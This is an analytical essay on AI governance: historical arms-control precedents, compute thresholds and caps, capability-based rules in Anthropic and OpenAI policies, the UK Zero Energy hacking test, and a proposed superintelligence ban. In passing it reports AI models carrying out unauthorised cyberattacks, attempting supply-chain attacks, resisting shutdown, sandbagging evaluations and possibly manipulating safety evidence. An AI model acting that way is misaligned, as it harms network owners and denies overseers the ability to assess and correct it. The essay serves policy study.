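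The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and replaced it with case-by-case review (NIH, *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects*, 2017). The review group considered only four projects up to 2024, including the two that had changed direction. The pause delayed some federally funded experiments. Nobody knows whether it made a pandemic less likely, because it did not apply to private money or to other countries, and there is no good count of similar work there.

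### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, signed in 1972 and in force since 1975, goes much further than a pause. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. Several countries that kept to it had already lost interest in these weapons. Canada, France and Britain ended their programmes in the 1950s, and the United States ended its offensive programme in 1969, according to NTI, an organisation that works against weapons of mass destruction.

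The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons programme. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) counts 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, spread across the ministries of defence, agriculture and health and the nominally civilian organisation Biopreparat. Tens of thousands of people worked on agents including anthrax, plague and smallpox.

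Outsiders had hints of the Soviet biological weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Western governments could not prove otherwise. The programme came to light largely because a senior scientist defected to Britain in 1989. Even then Mikhail Gorbachev denied that it existed, and Russia admitted it only in 1992, under Boris Yeltsin.

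It is still uncertain why Soviet leaders did this. American agents had fed the Soviet Union false information about US weapons research, and some historians suspect that this encouraged the programme. Leitenberg, who interviewed former officials and senior scientists, concludes that it did not. Even managers at Biopreparat did not know how the leadership had reached its decisions, so there is little direct evidence either way.

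### What separated success from failure

| Limit | Main substitute | Could others see a breach? | Gain from cheating | Did practitioners want it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships | Cruisers and carriers | Yes, during years of construction | Large but slow | Divided |
| Tests above ground | Underground tests | Yes, from fallout and flashes | Small | Divided |
| Missile launchers | More warheads per missile | Yes, from satellites | Small | Yes, while MIRVs stayed legal |
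| Recombinant DNA | Same experiments with precautions | Often, through grants and publications | A few months' lead | Yes, they proposed it |
| Gain-of-function | Other projects, other funders | Only in federally funded work | Modest | Divided |
| Biological weapons | Nuclear and conventional weapons | Rarely | A secret arsenal that rivals had given up | Not in the Soviet programme |

These six cases are famous rather than representative, so they cannot establish a general rule. But they suggest that a substitute is harmless, or even welcome, when it avoids the original danger. Underground tests kept fallout out of the air, and weakened bacteria made experiments safer. MIRVs, by contrast, served the same purpose as extra missiles and were more destabilising.

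Being able to detect violations mattered most where cheating offered a large advantage. Countries had no need to hide atmospheric nuclear tests when underground tests were legal and nearly as useful, whereas the Soviet biological weapons programme offered something no legal activity could. Other countries could observe a MIRV during its test flights but could not easily count the warheads on a missile once it was in its silo, so the easiest time to ban the technology was before either side had finished testing it. Support from practitioners also helped, mainly by reducing the number of people who wanted to cheat, but the Asilomar scientists had no influence over the secret Soviet programme.

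By these measures, a ban on RSI alone has poor prospects. Developers could reach many of the same poorly understood abilities by other routes, such as larger training runs, so the substitutes look more like MIRVs than like weakened bacteria. AI research runs on the same chips as ordinary work and is about as hard to see from outside as a weapons programme in a civilian laboratory. A cheater could gain more than in any of the six cases if self-improvement accelerates sharply, but would have much less reason to cheat if a shortage of compute holds it back. Many AI researchers say they want help to slow down, which is encouraging, but their employers already depend on AI for much of their research. Asilomar is a more promising precedent, because its rules steered researchers towards a safer way of doing the same work. So is the missed chance to ban MIRVs, because developers have not yet achieved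 full RSI and governments could still prohibit it before any company has a working version to protect.

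## What do compute thresholds catch and miss?

A limit on compute looks harder to get around than a ban on recursive self-improvement, because developers can switch to other techniques but nearly every route to a more capable model needs computing power. Several governments have already put compute thresholds into law, but crossing one triggers duties rather than a ban on training the model.

### Why regulate compute?

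A rule that applies before training must depend on something the developer already knows. Compute is suitable because a developer has to plan and pay for it in advance. A rule based on capability wouldn't work at that stage because, as Belfield (2024) points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, people often learn what a system can do only after its developer has trained or even released it. By then, the system may have done harm or someone may have stolen it.

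AI chips also come from very few companies. ASML alone makes the machines that print the finest circuits, TSMC manufactures almost all advanced logic chips, and three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). Belfield finds this supply chain more concentrated than the one for nuclear technology. Each product on the nuclear suppliers' control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have one to three. A government can therefore refuse chips to a developer that breaks the rules. It can't do the same with algorithms or data, because people can copy them easily.

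Large training runs are also hard to hide, because they need big buildings and a lot of electricity. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) describes compute as detectable, excludable and quantifiable.

### How to count training compute

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, nearly all of them weights. For each token, or piece of text, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make its prediction. The training algorithm performs about four more to work out how to change the parameters. Total training compute, *C*, is therefore roughly

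*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*

where *P* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give this formula as one way to make an estimate. For a model with 200 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the result is

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

This is above the EU's line of 10^25 and below the 10^26 that California uses.

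A developer can also estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by their running time, their peak speed and the share of that speed they actually reach. On 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips at half their peak speed, the same training run would take about six weeks. The European Commission accepts an error of up to 30% either way. An error of that size wouldn't change which side of the threshold this model is on, but a model with an estimated 9 × 10^24 FLOP could actually be above it.

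The formula assumes that a model uses every parameter for every token. Many recent models are sparse, meaning they use only some of their parameters at a time, and only those count towards training compute. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for each token. Training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU's threshold. A dense model with as many parameters, trained on as many tokens, would have needed 18 times as much compute.

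### Thresholds that trigger duties

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that amount, or of learning that the model will reach it. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer can argue that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones and should be exempt from the extra duties for systemic-risk models. The Commission can also impose those duties on a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

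Publishing a model's weights does not exempt the model. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns that a company cannot assume a model it keeps for internal use is exempt either. A company that modifies someone else's model usually takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the European market and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The National Law Review reports that amendments in 2026 delayed other parts of the Act but not the rules for the largest models.

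President Biden set a federal compute threshold by executive order in October 2023, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California then passed its own law, SB 53, described in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with the legislature on changes that brought it closer to California's law.

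| Rule | Threshold | Main duties above it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft | In force, with fines since August |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 FLOP | Report training runs and security measures to the government | Revoked |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | Publish safety information, report incidents, make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk | In force since January |
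| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | Publish a safety plan, report incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |

SB 53 sets penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which is little for a company that spends far more on a single model. Frontier developers have no strong reason to stay below any of these compute thresholds, since crossing one adds work but does not stop a project.

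Regulators rely on developers to report how much compute they used. Ansari notes that neither the EU nor the United States has an independent technical way to check the figures. The leading companies rarely publish them, so outsiders depend on estimates. Rahman cites estimates of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4 and 6.6 × 10^25 for GPT-5, and a published figure of 3.8 × 10^25 for Meta's Llama 3.1. All three are above the EU's threshold and below California's.

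These figures also show that training compute tracks ability only loosely. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, almost two and a half years after GPT-4, and was far more capable, but it used only about three times as much compute. If OpenAI had doubled its training compute every six months, in line with Ansari's figure for frontier models, GPT-5 would have used more than 25 times as much as GPT-4.

### Caps that forbid training

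A cap is much stricter than a threshold that triggers duties, because nobody may train a model above the cap. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for enforcing international agreements on AI, four of which specify a number. These four are the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the "pause button" for large training runs proposed in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by the physicist Anthony Aguirre.

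| Proposal | Training forbidden above | Other rules begin at | Limit on processing speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP; 10^23 for post-training | 10^22 FLOP (monitoring) | None |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | – | None |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP (licence) | 10^19 FLOP per second |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP (licence) | 10^20 FLOP per second |

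Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10^25 only as an example of a starting point, so their number is less firm than the others.

The strictest cap is a thousandth of the loosest. A cap of 10^24 would have ruled out both DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4, while a cap of 10^27 would allow a training run about 15 times as large as the estimate for GPT-5. Scher and colleagues want to stop development well short of the current frontier, whereas Miotti and Aguirre would let it continue for a while under licence.

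The limits on computing speed can matter more than the accompanying caps on total training compute. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second at its peak, so 10^19 per second corresponds to about 10,000 of these chips. At that speed, a run of 10^27 FLOP would take more than three years, compared with about four months at Aguirre's limit. A speed limit can also restrict inference, which a cap on training does not cover.

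Another proposal would limit the number of chips in use by restricting the buildings that house them. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to stop construction of AI data centres in the United States. The moratorium would last until national safeguards ensured that AI was safe, that workers shared in its economic gains, and that it did not raise electricity prices or damage communities and the environment. The bill would also ban exports of AI computing equipment to countries without similar safeguards (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). More than 100 local communities had already adopted moratoriums.

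A moratorium on new data centres would leave developers fewer ways around it than a cap on each model, because training, inference and AI-led research all need data centres. But it would not reduce the computing power that companies already have. They could move chips from serving customers to training and, unless the law also covered replacements, put faster chips into existing buildings. They could also build in countries that met the export conditions. Countries that make their own chips could carry on as before, which would shrink the American lead in compute that some plans for a slowdown rely on. The conditions for ending the moratorium are also very broad, so a dispute over electricity prices could prolong it after the safety problems had been solved, or pressure from industry could end it before then.

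### Why a fixed number goes out of date

People who think the EU's compute threshold is outdated disagree about whether to raise or lower it. Some want to raise it because frontier developers use more compute every year, so a threshold that once separated the leaders from everyone else soon catches ordinary models. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April 2026 that tens of models would probably cross the EU's threshold within months. France and Germany had already pushed for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). One group of researchers whom Ansari cites recommends 10^26.

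As algorithms improve, a new model just below a compute threshold can be as capable as an older one well above it. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a threshold meant to prevent dangerous capabilities has to fall over time.

Both arguments can be right, because they concern different purposes. The EU defines systemic risk by comparison with the most advanced models, which keep using more compute. A cap is usually meant to keep everyone below a fixed level of danger, and reaching that level takes less compute each year.

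How fast a fixed cap loses its effect depends on how fast algorithms improve. The table shows what happens to a cap of 10^25 FLOP after three years at three assumed rates of improvement.

| Assumed gain in efficiency per year | A 10^25 FLOP run after three years matches an initial run of | Cap needed to hold ability constant |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 8 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 3 times | 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP | 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP |
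| 5 times | 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP | 8 × 10^22 FLOP |

At the middle rate, developers who obeyed the cap could build a model after three years that would have needed 27 times as much compute when the cap began.

The cap would still slow them down. Suppose they start at the cap and would otherwise have quadrupled their training compute every year. With efficiency also tripling each year, their progress would have been equivalent to multiplying compute by 12 annually. They would have achieved the 27-fold gain in about 16 months, instead of the three years it takes under the cap.

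This calculation assumes that the cap doesn't affect the search for better algorithms. The cap could speed up that search, because a company barred from training a very large model has more chips left for experiments and a stronger reason to look for methods that need less compute. It could also slow the search if the benefits of some methods appear only in very large models. If AI systems accelerate research, any fixed cap loses its effect sooner.

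Belfield supports compute thresholds but concedes that his proposals would be much less compelling if algorithms improved significantly or training no longer required large, concentrated data centres.

### What the count leaves out

**Reinforcement learning.** The EU counts reinforcement learning as training. The European Commission generally wants developers to include all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. If a model generates 100 private samples and the developer trains it on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. But the formula 6 × *P* × *D* was made for pretraining and leaves out the compute used to generate the samples. Post-training can also add a lot of ability for relatively little compute, which makes total compute a poorer guide to what the model can do. Scher and colleagues therefore propose a separate, lower cap of 10^23 FLOP for post-training. Under that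 cap, a model with 200 billion parameters could generate at most about 250 billion tokens of practice, which would leave no compute for training on them.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) shows that the duties in force and the revoked US order all depend on training compute, and that none has a threshold for inference. To illustrate the gap, Ansari suggests that a model that answers in a single pass might need 10^26 FLOP of training for an ability that takes only 10^24 in a model that makes repeated attempts or reasons for longer.

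Repeated attempts help most when a computer can check the answer. Suppose a model solves a hard programming problem in 5% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent. With 50 attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. The developer pays for the extra compute each time the model is used, instead of once in training. That is expensive for a chatbot with millions of users, but worthwhile for a small number of valuable tasks, such as AI research or a cyberattack.

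**Distillation.** When a developer trains a small "student" model on the output of a larger "parent", the European Commission does not count the compute used to train the parent towards the student's total. Suppose a parent with a trillion parameters generates one trillion tokens for a student with 20 billion parameters, which trains on 10 trillion tokens overall. Training the student takes 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Generating the tokens takes another 2 × 10^24, which counts if the tokens are not public. Together these come to less than a third of the EU's threshold, although the student may have acquired much of its ability from a parent trained with 10^26 FLOP or more.

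For this reason, the bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered some distilled models, if their compute cost more than $5 million. Distillation is less of a problem for a worldwide cap, because the cap would also apply to every new parent model. However, parent models built before the cap or in countries outside the agreement would remain available.

**Research.** The European Commission also leaves experiments out of a model's compute total if they improve the model only through "lessons learnt by humans". This is reasonable while people do the research, since nobody could say how much of the compute used in last year's failed experiments should count towards this year's model. But the Commission's July 2025 guidelines do not settle whether the exemption still applies when an AI agent runs the experiment and learns the lesson.

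New methods let developers spread a single training run over many separate sites with much less communication between them. Training this way is less efficient, but a large run no longer has to take place in one large, visible data centre.

**Narrow models.** A model can be dangerous without being large or general. Models for images, speech or biological data use very different amounts of compute from text models. The revoked US order accounted for this with a threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of its general threshold. The EU's rules for systemic risk apply only to general-purpose models.

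### Can better rules fix these problems?

The simplest remedy is to update the threshold regularly. The European Commission must do this when technology requires it and can do so without a new law, but as of September 2026 the threshold was still 10^25. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a panel of experts that could revise a cap quickly. The panel would monitor a broad set of capability tests and lower the cap whenever a model reached a given score with less compute than before. The cap would then depend on the same kind of test as a direct limit on capability, but an error in one test would matter less because the tests would only adjust the cap and would not have to detect every danger.

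A cap could also fall automatically, for example by two-thirds each year. Developers would know what to expect and could not lobby a panel for delay. But this schedule assumes that efficiency triples each year. If it rose fivefold instead, the cap after three years would allow 4.6 times as much effective compute (compute adjusted for efficiency) as intended. As the cap falls, more companies and smaller facilities also become capable of violating it, which makes inspection harder.

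Another approach is to regulate companies by their size or spending. SB 53 combines this approach with a compute threshold, applying its heaviest duties only to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have also applied a cost threshold of $100 million per model.

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) warn against relying on ordinary measures of company size. DeepSeek built a very influential model with a small organisation, and Anthropic and OpenAI have few employees relative to their importance. A rule based on size could miss such companies and cover a large bank or carmaker that was only experimenting with AI.

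A threshold for a company's total spending on AI research would avoid part of this problem. It would cover experiments, reinforcement learning and the inference compute of AI researchers, so a developer could not avoid it by moving money from one stage to another. But a fixed sum buys more computing power as chips improve, so this threshold would also need updating. It would also identify only which companies to watch, not which of their models were dangerous.

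The usual answer to training spread over many sites is to require registration of smaller groups of chips. Scher and colleagues would require it for any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. Rahman thinks registration should also depend on how much memory a cluster has. Both proposals would put far more facilities under supervision than a rule for giant data centres, and would burden universities and companies that have no plans to train a frontier model.

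Inference needs its own rules. Ansari examines 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting how people use models after training, such as checks on the customers of cloud providers. Fifteen rely on technology already in commercial use. They work best when the company running the model cooperates, and none is adequate against a determined state. Monitoring individual queries also intrudes on users' privacy much more than monitoring a training run.

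Bommasani and colleagues conclude that compute should not be the only criterion, and that it may work best as an inexpensive first filter to pick out the few models that deserve attention. Tests of those models' abilities or evidence of their effects would then determine which duties apply. Compute suits this role because developers can estimate it before training. Mistakes would also have fairly minor consequences, because a harmless model above the threshold would only get an unnecessary examination, and regulators could still select a dangerous model below it for examination. The EU's rules already work partly this way.

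A compute cap blocks harmless models above the limit and allows dangerous ones below it, with no second stage to correct these errors. Miotti and Aguirre reduce this problem by requiring a licence from 10^25 FLOP and banning training runs outright only from 10^27 FLOP. Scher and colleagues accept the loss of harmless models because they think the danger is too great to wait for better measurements. They also propose restricting research into more efficient algorithms, which would otherwise allow more capable models under the cap every year.

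## Can a law set a limit on capability?

A law can also restrict a dangerous ability directly, regardless of how much compute went into the model. Suppose a legislature fears AI systems that can break into power grids. A compute cap would prevent such systems only until better algorithms made them possible under the cap. A capability threshold would cover any model with that ability, whether it came from a larger training run, more reinforcement learning, distillation or longer reasoning. Developers could not avoid the law by switching methods, and models without that ability could be any size.

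A legal limit on capability works only if someone can reliably measure what a model can do before it does any harm, and such measurement is difficult.

### If-then rules at Anthropic and OpenAI

In 2023, Anthropic and OpenAI published safety policies based on capability thresholds. Under these policies, if a model can do a certain thing, the developer must take certain precautions or stop.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, includes a threshold for the automation of AI research. Anthropic will consider it crossed if its models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at a competitive cost (within a factor of five). It will also consider it crossed if AI capabilities advance, or seem about to advance, at twice the fastest pace sustained over a long period without much help from AI, provided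 that automation plausibly accounts for much of the doubling and the trend points to further acceleration. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so if a normal year brings a ninefold gain in effective compute, a doubled year brings an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

Anthropic changed this definition in April and again in July, and concedes that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". Under the July version, the threshold is not crossed if, for example, AI makes research three times as productive while new ideas become three times as hard to find, because progress continues at its old pace and nothing suggests that it will speed up. AI could be doing most of the company's research by then, but neither part of the definition would apply as long as it could not replace the whole staff.

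Anthropic said in November that it had met the acceleration part of the definition, although METR's estimate of the speedup was too uncertain to settle the question on its own.

Crossing the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. The company plans to log all critical AI development, have AI search the logs for suspicious behaviour, pursue ambitious security projects, and publish risk reports that at least one outside expert reviews. For the industry as a whole, it recommends much more, including that every developer at this level make a strong argument that neither a leading state nor an insider could cause a catastrophe with a stolen model, and that the model has no dangerous goals of its own.

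Anthropic promises to delay development for the sake of such safety standards in only two situations: when it has a clear lead, meaning no competitor will soon have a comparable model, and when there is strong evidence that all competitors at this level can already make the same argument. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases. The two conditions follow the logic of the two-developer game.

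OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of capability. "High" capability could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and "Critical" capability could create entirely new ones. In cybersecurity, one criterion for Critical is that a model, given only a general goal, can devise and carry out a new attack on a well-defended target from start to finish. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development.

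OpenAI treats doubt about a model's capabilities as a reason to act. It slowed its work on Astra because, as it announced in August, it could not rule out that the model had Critical cyber capabilities. The Critical threshold changed the conditions under which OpenAI developed and sold Astra, and OpenAI itself decided whether those conditions were good enough.

The law already gives these policies some support. To meet Californian and EU requirements, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. But neither California nor the EU sets a level of capability at which a developer must stop.

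### The Zero Energy test

The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests frontier models, builds simulated company networks for models to attack. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one called The Last Ones, a small and weakly defended network with a deliberately planted way in. The institute reported that the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps.

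The institute then spent five months building a much harder network, Zero Energy, which simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. It worked with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. This time nobody planted a weakness, so a model had to find its own way in. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported the results on 1 December. The times and costs in the table come from *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

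| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, tested them and built their own tools, behaviour the institute had not seen in its earlier tests. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, which puts the 95% lower confidence bound on its success rate at 78%, so luck is not a plausible explanation.

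Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. The network had automated defences but no security team watching it. A setup error gave the models more internal access than the institute intended, though still no login credentials. The network was also smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, which left fewer ways in but also less to search. The result does not show that the models could avoid detection or do lasting damage. The institute calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", because the models' abilities probably extend beyond what this network required.

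The institute also switched off the safeguards that make the public models refuse to help with hacking. This is the right way to test for a limit on capability, since someone who stole the weights could remove the safeguards too, but it makes the result weak evidence of what an ordinary customer could do.

The institute concluded that its findings support OpenAI's Critical rating for both models. OpenAI had given GPT-6.2 Astra that rating when it launched the model in November, with tighter safeguards on high-risk requests and a less restricted version for approved security workers. The National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organisations to connect fewer systems to the internet and to fix flaws within hours. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the centre thinks the latest models could possibly, "perhaps likely", break into some British company networks,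 especially those that do not meet basic standards. It also warns against concluding that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

So a model crossed one of the most serious thresholds in OpenAI's framework, a government body confirmed it, and the model stayed on sale. That may be reasonable if the safeguards hold, because defenders need the same skills to find their own weaknesses. But access controls work only while developers control every model that has this ability. The National Cyber Security Centre expects models with published weights to reach a similar level during 2027. By then, OpenAI's safeguards will have given defenders some months to prepare, but its framework cannot restrict those models.

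### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed that Congress ban anyone from developing or deploying superintelligent AI. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines such AI as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition also includes any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for instance by "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government".

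The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had rules and a process for reviewing models. The agency would monitor frontier systems and oversee the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. A company that violated the bans or the pause would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means losing its right to exist. A person could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty the sponsors compare to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

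Whether the definition covers present models depends on how a court reads it.

| Wording | A reading that covers present models | A reading that spares them |
|---|---|---|
| "Human" performance | A typical adult's | The best specialist's in each field |
| "A broad range of domains or tasks" | Many tasks, such as programming, translation and mathematics | Nearly all mental work, including long projects |
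| "Easily be modified" | Adding tools, computing time or further training | Changing a setting |

Today's frontier models are already superintelligent on the readings in the middle column. Claude, for example, is far better than a skilled researcher at making training code run faster. The same models fall short on the stricter readings, since OpenAI's agents still fail at many research tasks that take a person a few hours. According to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, an earlier Senate bill defined superintelligence more narrowly, as AI that can work alone for long periods in open-ended environments, equals people in most domains, and might modify itself to escape human control.

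In November, the libertarian magazine Reason objected in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* that the bill would outlaw existing systems, and reported that the ban extends to systems with listed "precursor" traits. The sponsors' examples of dangerous abilities support the objection. One is "conducting unauthorized cyberattacks", which OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face in July. An attack is unauthorised if the network's owner hasn't permitted it, so any model that can test a network's defences with permission can also attack one without it. An agency that removed this ability would also deprive defenders of a tool they use.

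Another example is "subverting shutdown commands". The sponsors' announcement includes systems with this ability in the ban, but under their summary the agency would supervise the removal of the ability. The difference matters because a developer might be able to repair a model that resists shutdown, whereas the bill's remedy for superintelligence is to destroy it.

The sponsors argue that the companies have already lost control of their systems and broken their own promises. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, cites incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. It also quotes earlier commitments, such as OpenAI's pledge to "halt further development" if it lacked adequate safeguards, and says none of the three has taken meaningful steps to honour them. Anthropic's withdrawal of its pause commitment supports the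 charge of broken promises, although the pauses of summer 2026 count against it.

A supporter might argue that the bill is right to cover present models because its sponsors want to pause advanced development. This argument supports the pause better than the permanent ban. An overly broad pause delays harmless work until the new agency writes its rules, but an overly broad ban would require the destruction of models that millions of people use. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by stating which people a model must equal to fall under the ban, in how many fields and with how much independence.

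The severe penalties create another difficulty because an AI developer, unlike someone who builds a nuclear weapon, may discover only after training that they have built something forbidden. If a positive test is evidence of a crime, the developer also has a strong reason not to test thoroughly. In September it was unclear how much support the bill would receive, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). In November Casar named a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement as a priority for the next Congress.

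### Why absence is so hard to prove

A single success proves that a model has an ability, but a failure is weak evidence that the model lacks it. Thesis9 notes that GPT-5.6 Sol, which never solved Zero Energy, might have done so with a larger budget or different prompting.

Twelve successes in 12 independent runs are almost conclusive evidence that the model has the capability being tested. A model that failed all 12 could still be dangerous, because the 95% upper bound on its success rate would be 22%. An attacker with a 22% chance per attempt has a 99% chance of at least one success in 20 attempts.

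More attempts would lower the bound, but only for the setup that the testers chose. In 2024 Anthropic found that some of its own evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as letting a model reason step by step or make several attempts and keep the best (Anthropic, 2026). It judged the resulting risk to be low. The AI Security Institute partly addresses this problem by plotting progress on The Last Ones against the number of tokens a model used, up to 100 million, so readers can see how the result depends on token use, but no chart can account for prompting methods that haven't been invented yet.

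A model may also hide an ability by deliberately underperforming on tests, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI lists sandbagging among the risks it is still learning to evaluate. Testers can train a copy of the model on similar tasks and see whether its score rises sharply, but they have to know which ability to look for. The problem gets worse once AI does much of a company's research. Anthropic warns that AI systems might then produce much of the evidence about their own safety, and that analysts would have to consider whether the systems had manipulated it.

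**Saturation.** A test also stops being informative when every new model passes it. OpenAI's score on one hacking exercise rose from 27% to 76% in three months of 2025, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). GPT-6 Astra then scored 100% on another public test, ExploitBench, according to Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. The AI Security Institute expected the Zero Energy test to stay informative for much longer than it did.

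Saturation matters less for a single threshold than for tracking progress. If a test represents the feared ability well, passing it by any margin is enough to trigger the rule. But the institute now needs a harder network to distinguish one Critical model from a far more dangerous one. Some tests are not yet saturated. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, reports that Astra solved 39% of its "Hard" challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and that neither model solved an "Elite" one.

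### Margins, early warnings and forecasts

A developer can leave a margin for error by acting before a model reaches the dangerous level. Anthropic's original policy called for a sixfold buffer, so that tests would detect warning signs while a model had only about one-sixth of the effective compute at which it might become dangerous. Anthropic dropped this requirement in 2024 because it could not predict with confidence how far a model was from that level. The new policy called for a full assessment whenever effective compute had risen fourfold or six months of post-training improvements had accumulated. Frequent testing limits how far a model can advance unnoticed, but a model could still reach the dangerous level through a sudden jump between tests.

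Easier tests can also provide a warning. A model that can't complete The Last Ones, even with generous help, is very unlikely to solve Zero Energy. Testers can therefore use the easier test to rule out the harder ability, but only until a model passes it. A model first completed The Last Ones only about half a year before one solved Zero Energy, which is little time for a legislature to respond. Anthropic suggests that it may be sensible to add earlier thresholds that are easier to measure and have milder consequences.

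Forecasts could give developers notice before they start training. The AI Security Institute estimates the length of cybersecurity tasks that AI can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long the tasks take human experts. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months, but by February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that newer models have since outpaced even that. If a threshold were set at tasks 16 times as long as AI could manage, the earlier estimate would put it 32 months away and the later one 19, so a margin based on the earlier estimate would have been more than a year too generous.

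Such a trend also describes the whole field, but a legal limit has to apply to individual models. Developers can forecast a planned model's pretraining loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, but this is only indirect evidence of whether the model will be able to hack a network.

None of these methods can prove that an ability is absent, so a law has to specify who bears the burden of proof. If the regulator must prove that a model has the ability, weak tests and sandbagging will let dangerous models through. If the developer must prove that it doesn't, hardly any frontier model could qualify, and the threshold would become a general ban. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that it found it "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models had reached its own research threshold, and that its assessments had become more subjective than it would like.

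A law could instead attach different consequences to different degrees of evidence. When a developer can't rule out a dangerous ability, the law could require tighter security, limits on internal use and tests by a public body, much as OpenAI's framework treats doubt as a reason for precautions. If those tests show the ability is present, the law could require a halt, and reserve prison sentences for people who knowingly continue after that.

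## Can pretraining loss serve as a shared limit?

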